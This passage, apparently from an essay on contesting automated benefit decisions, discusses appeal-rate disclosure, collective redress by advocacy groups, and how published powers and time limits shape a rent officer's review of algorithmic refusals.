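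From 2026, a federal rule required insurers to post on their websites what share of requests they deny and what share of appeals succeed, partly so that people could compare plans. KFF found the figures hard to locate and interpret, and most insurers used different formats. Few patients would have been able to use the figures, but KFF compiled the results for 14 insurers side by side.

KFF also couldn't fill some gaps in the data, because insurers have to publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected 5,000 appeals or received none. If the rent office wants outsiders to be able to check its work, it should publish the counts as well, in the same format other cities use.

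Edwards and Veale want more attention for impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf. Such an agency could use individual appeals to seek changes to the system. If a housing charity saw that nine of the city's last 20 successful appeals involved double payments, it could ask the city to change the formula and reopen the old refusals. A public register of appeals, with the names removed, would let any charity do this without finding the applicants.

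Groups tend to take up problems that affect many people, so someone with a rare problem may find no help. They can also be slow. The Uber drivers waited about six years for a decision on the deactivations. The cleaner has to pay the landlord this month, so a group's investigation can't replace a letter that shows who can reverse the refusal now.

### What a public statement does for the reviewer

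An appeal also can't have much effect if the officer who reads it has little agency. Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017), in *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, studied how automation might change what people can do in air traffic management, public crisis management and crowd evacuation. The air traffic researchers they interviewed said controllers already have little agency, because procedures determine most of what controllers do. If software took over small scheduling decisions, controllers could concentrate on larger ones.

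A participant in the evacuation project said that an operator wanting to cut costs could instead have each member of staff monitor five times as many cameras. Similarly, the rent officer could use the time that software saves to study difficult claims, or could be given five times as many files. Følstad and colleagues spoke mostly to people developing these systems, so their generally hopeful findings are expectations rather than measured results.

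If the city published its officer's powers, such as asking for documents and awarding the benefit without a manager's approval, the officer could cite them to a manager who quietly discouraged reversals, as some did in Poland's employment offices. Applicants would also know what to send, so the officer would see payslips more often and have better grounds for departing from the score.

However, the statement would also expose the officer to blame for not using every power it lists. An officer who may ask for documents but has four minutes per file will rarely ask for them. The city should therefore publish the officer's limits, such as the time per file, along with the powers.

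A clear statement would probably bring in more appeals as well. At half an hour each, the current 50 appeals take 25 hours a year. If the number rose to 200 and the officer's hours stayed the same, each appeal would get seven and a half minutes. The officer would have the same powers but much less time to use them on each appeal. To keep half an hour for each, the city would have to pay for another 75 hours a year.
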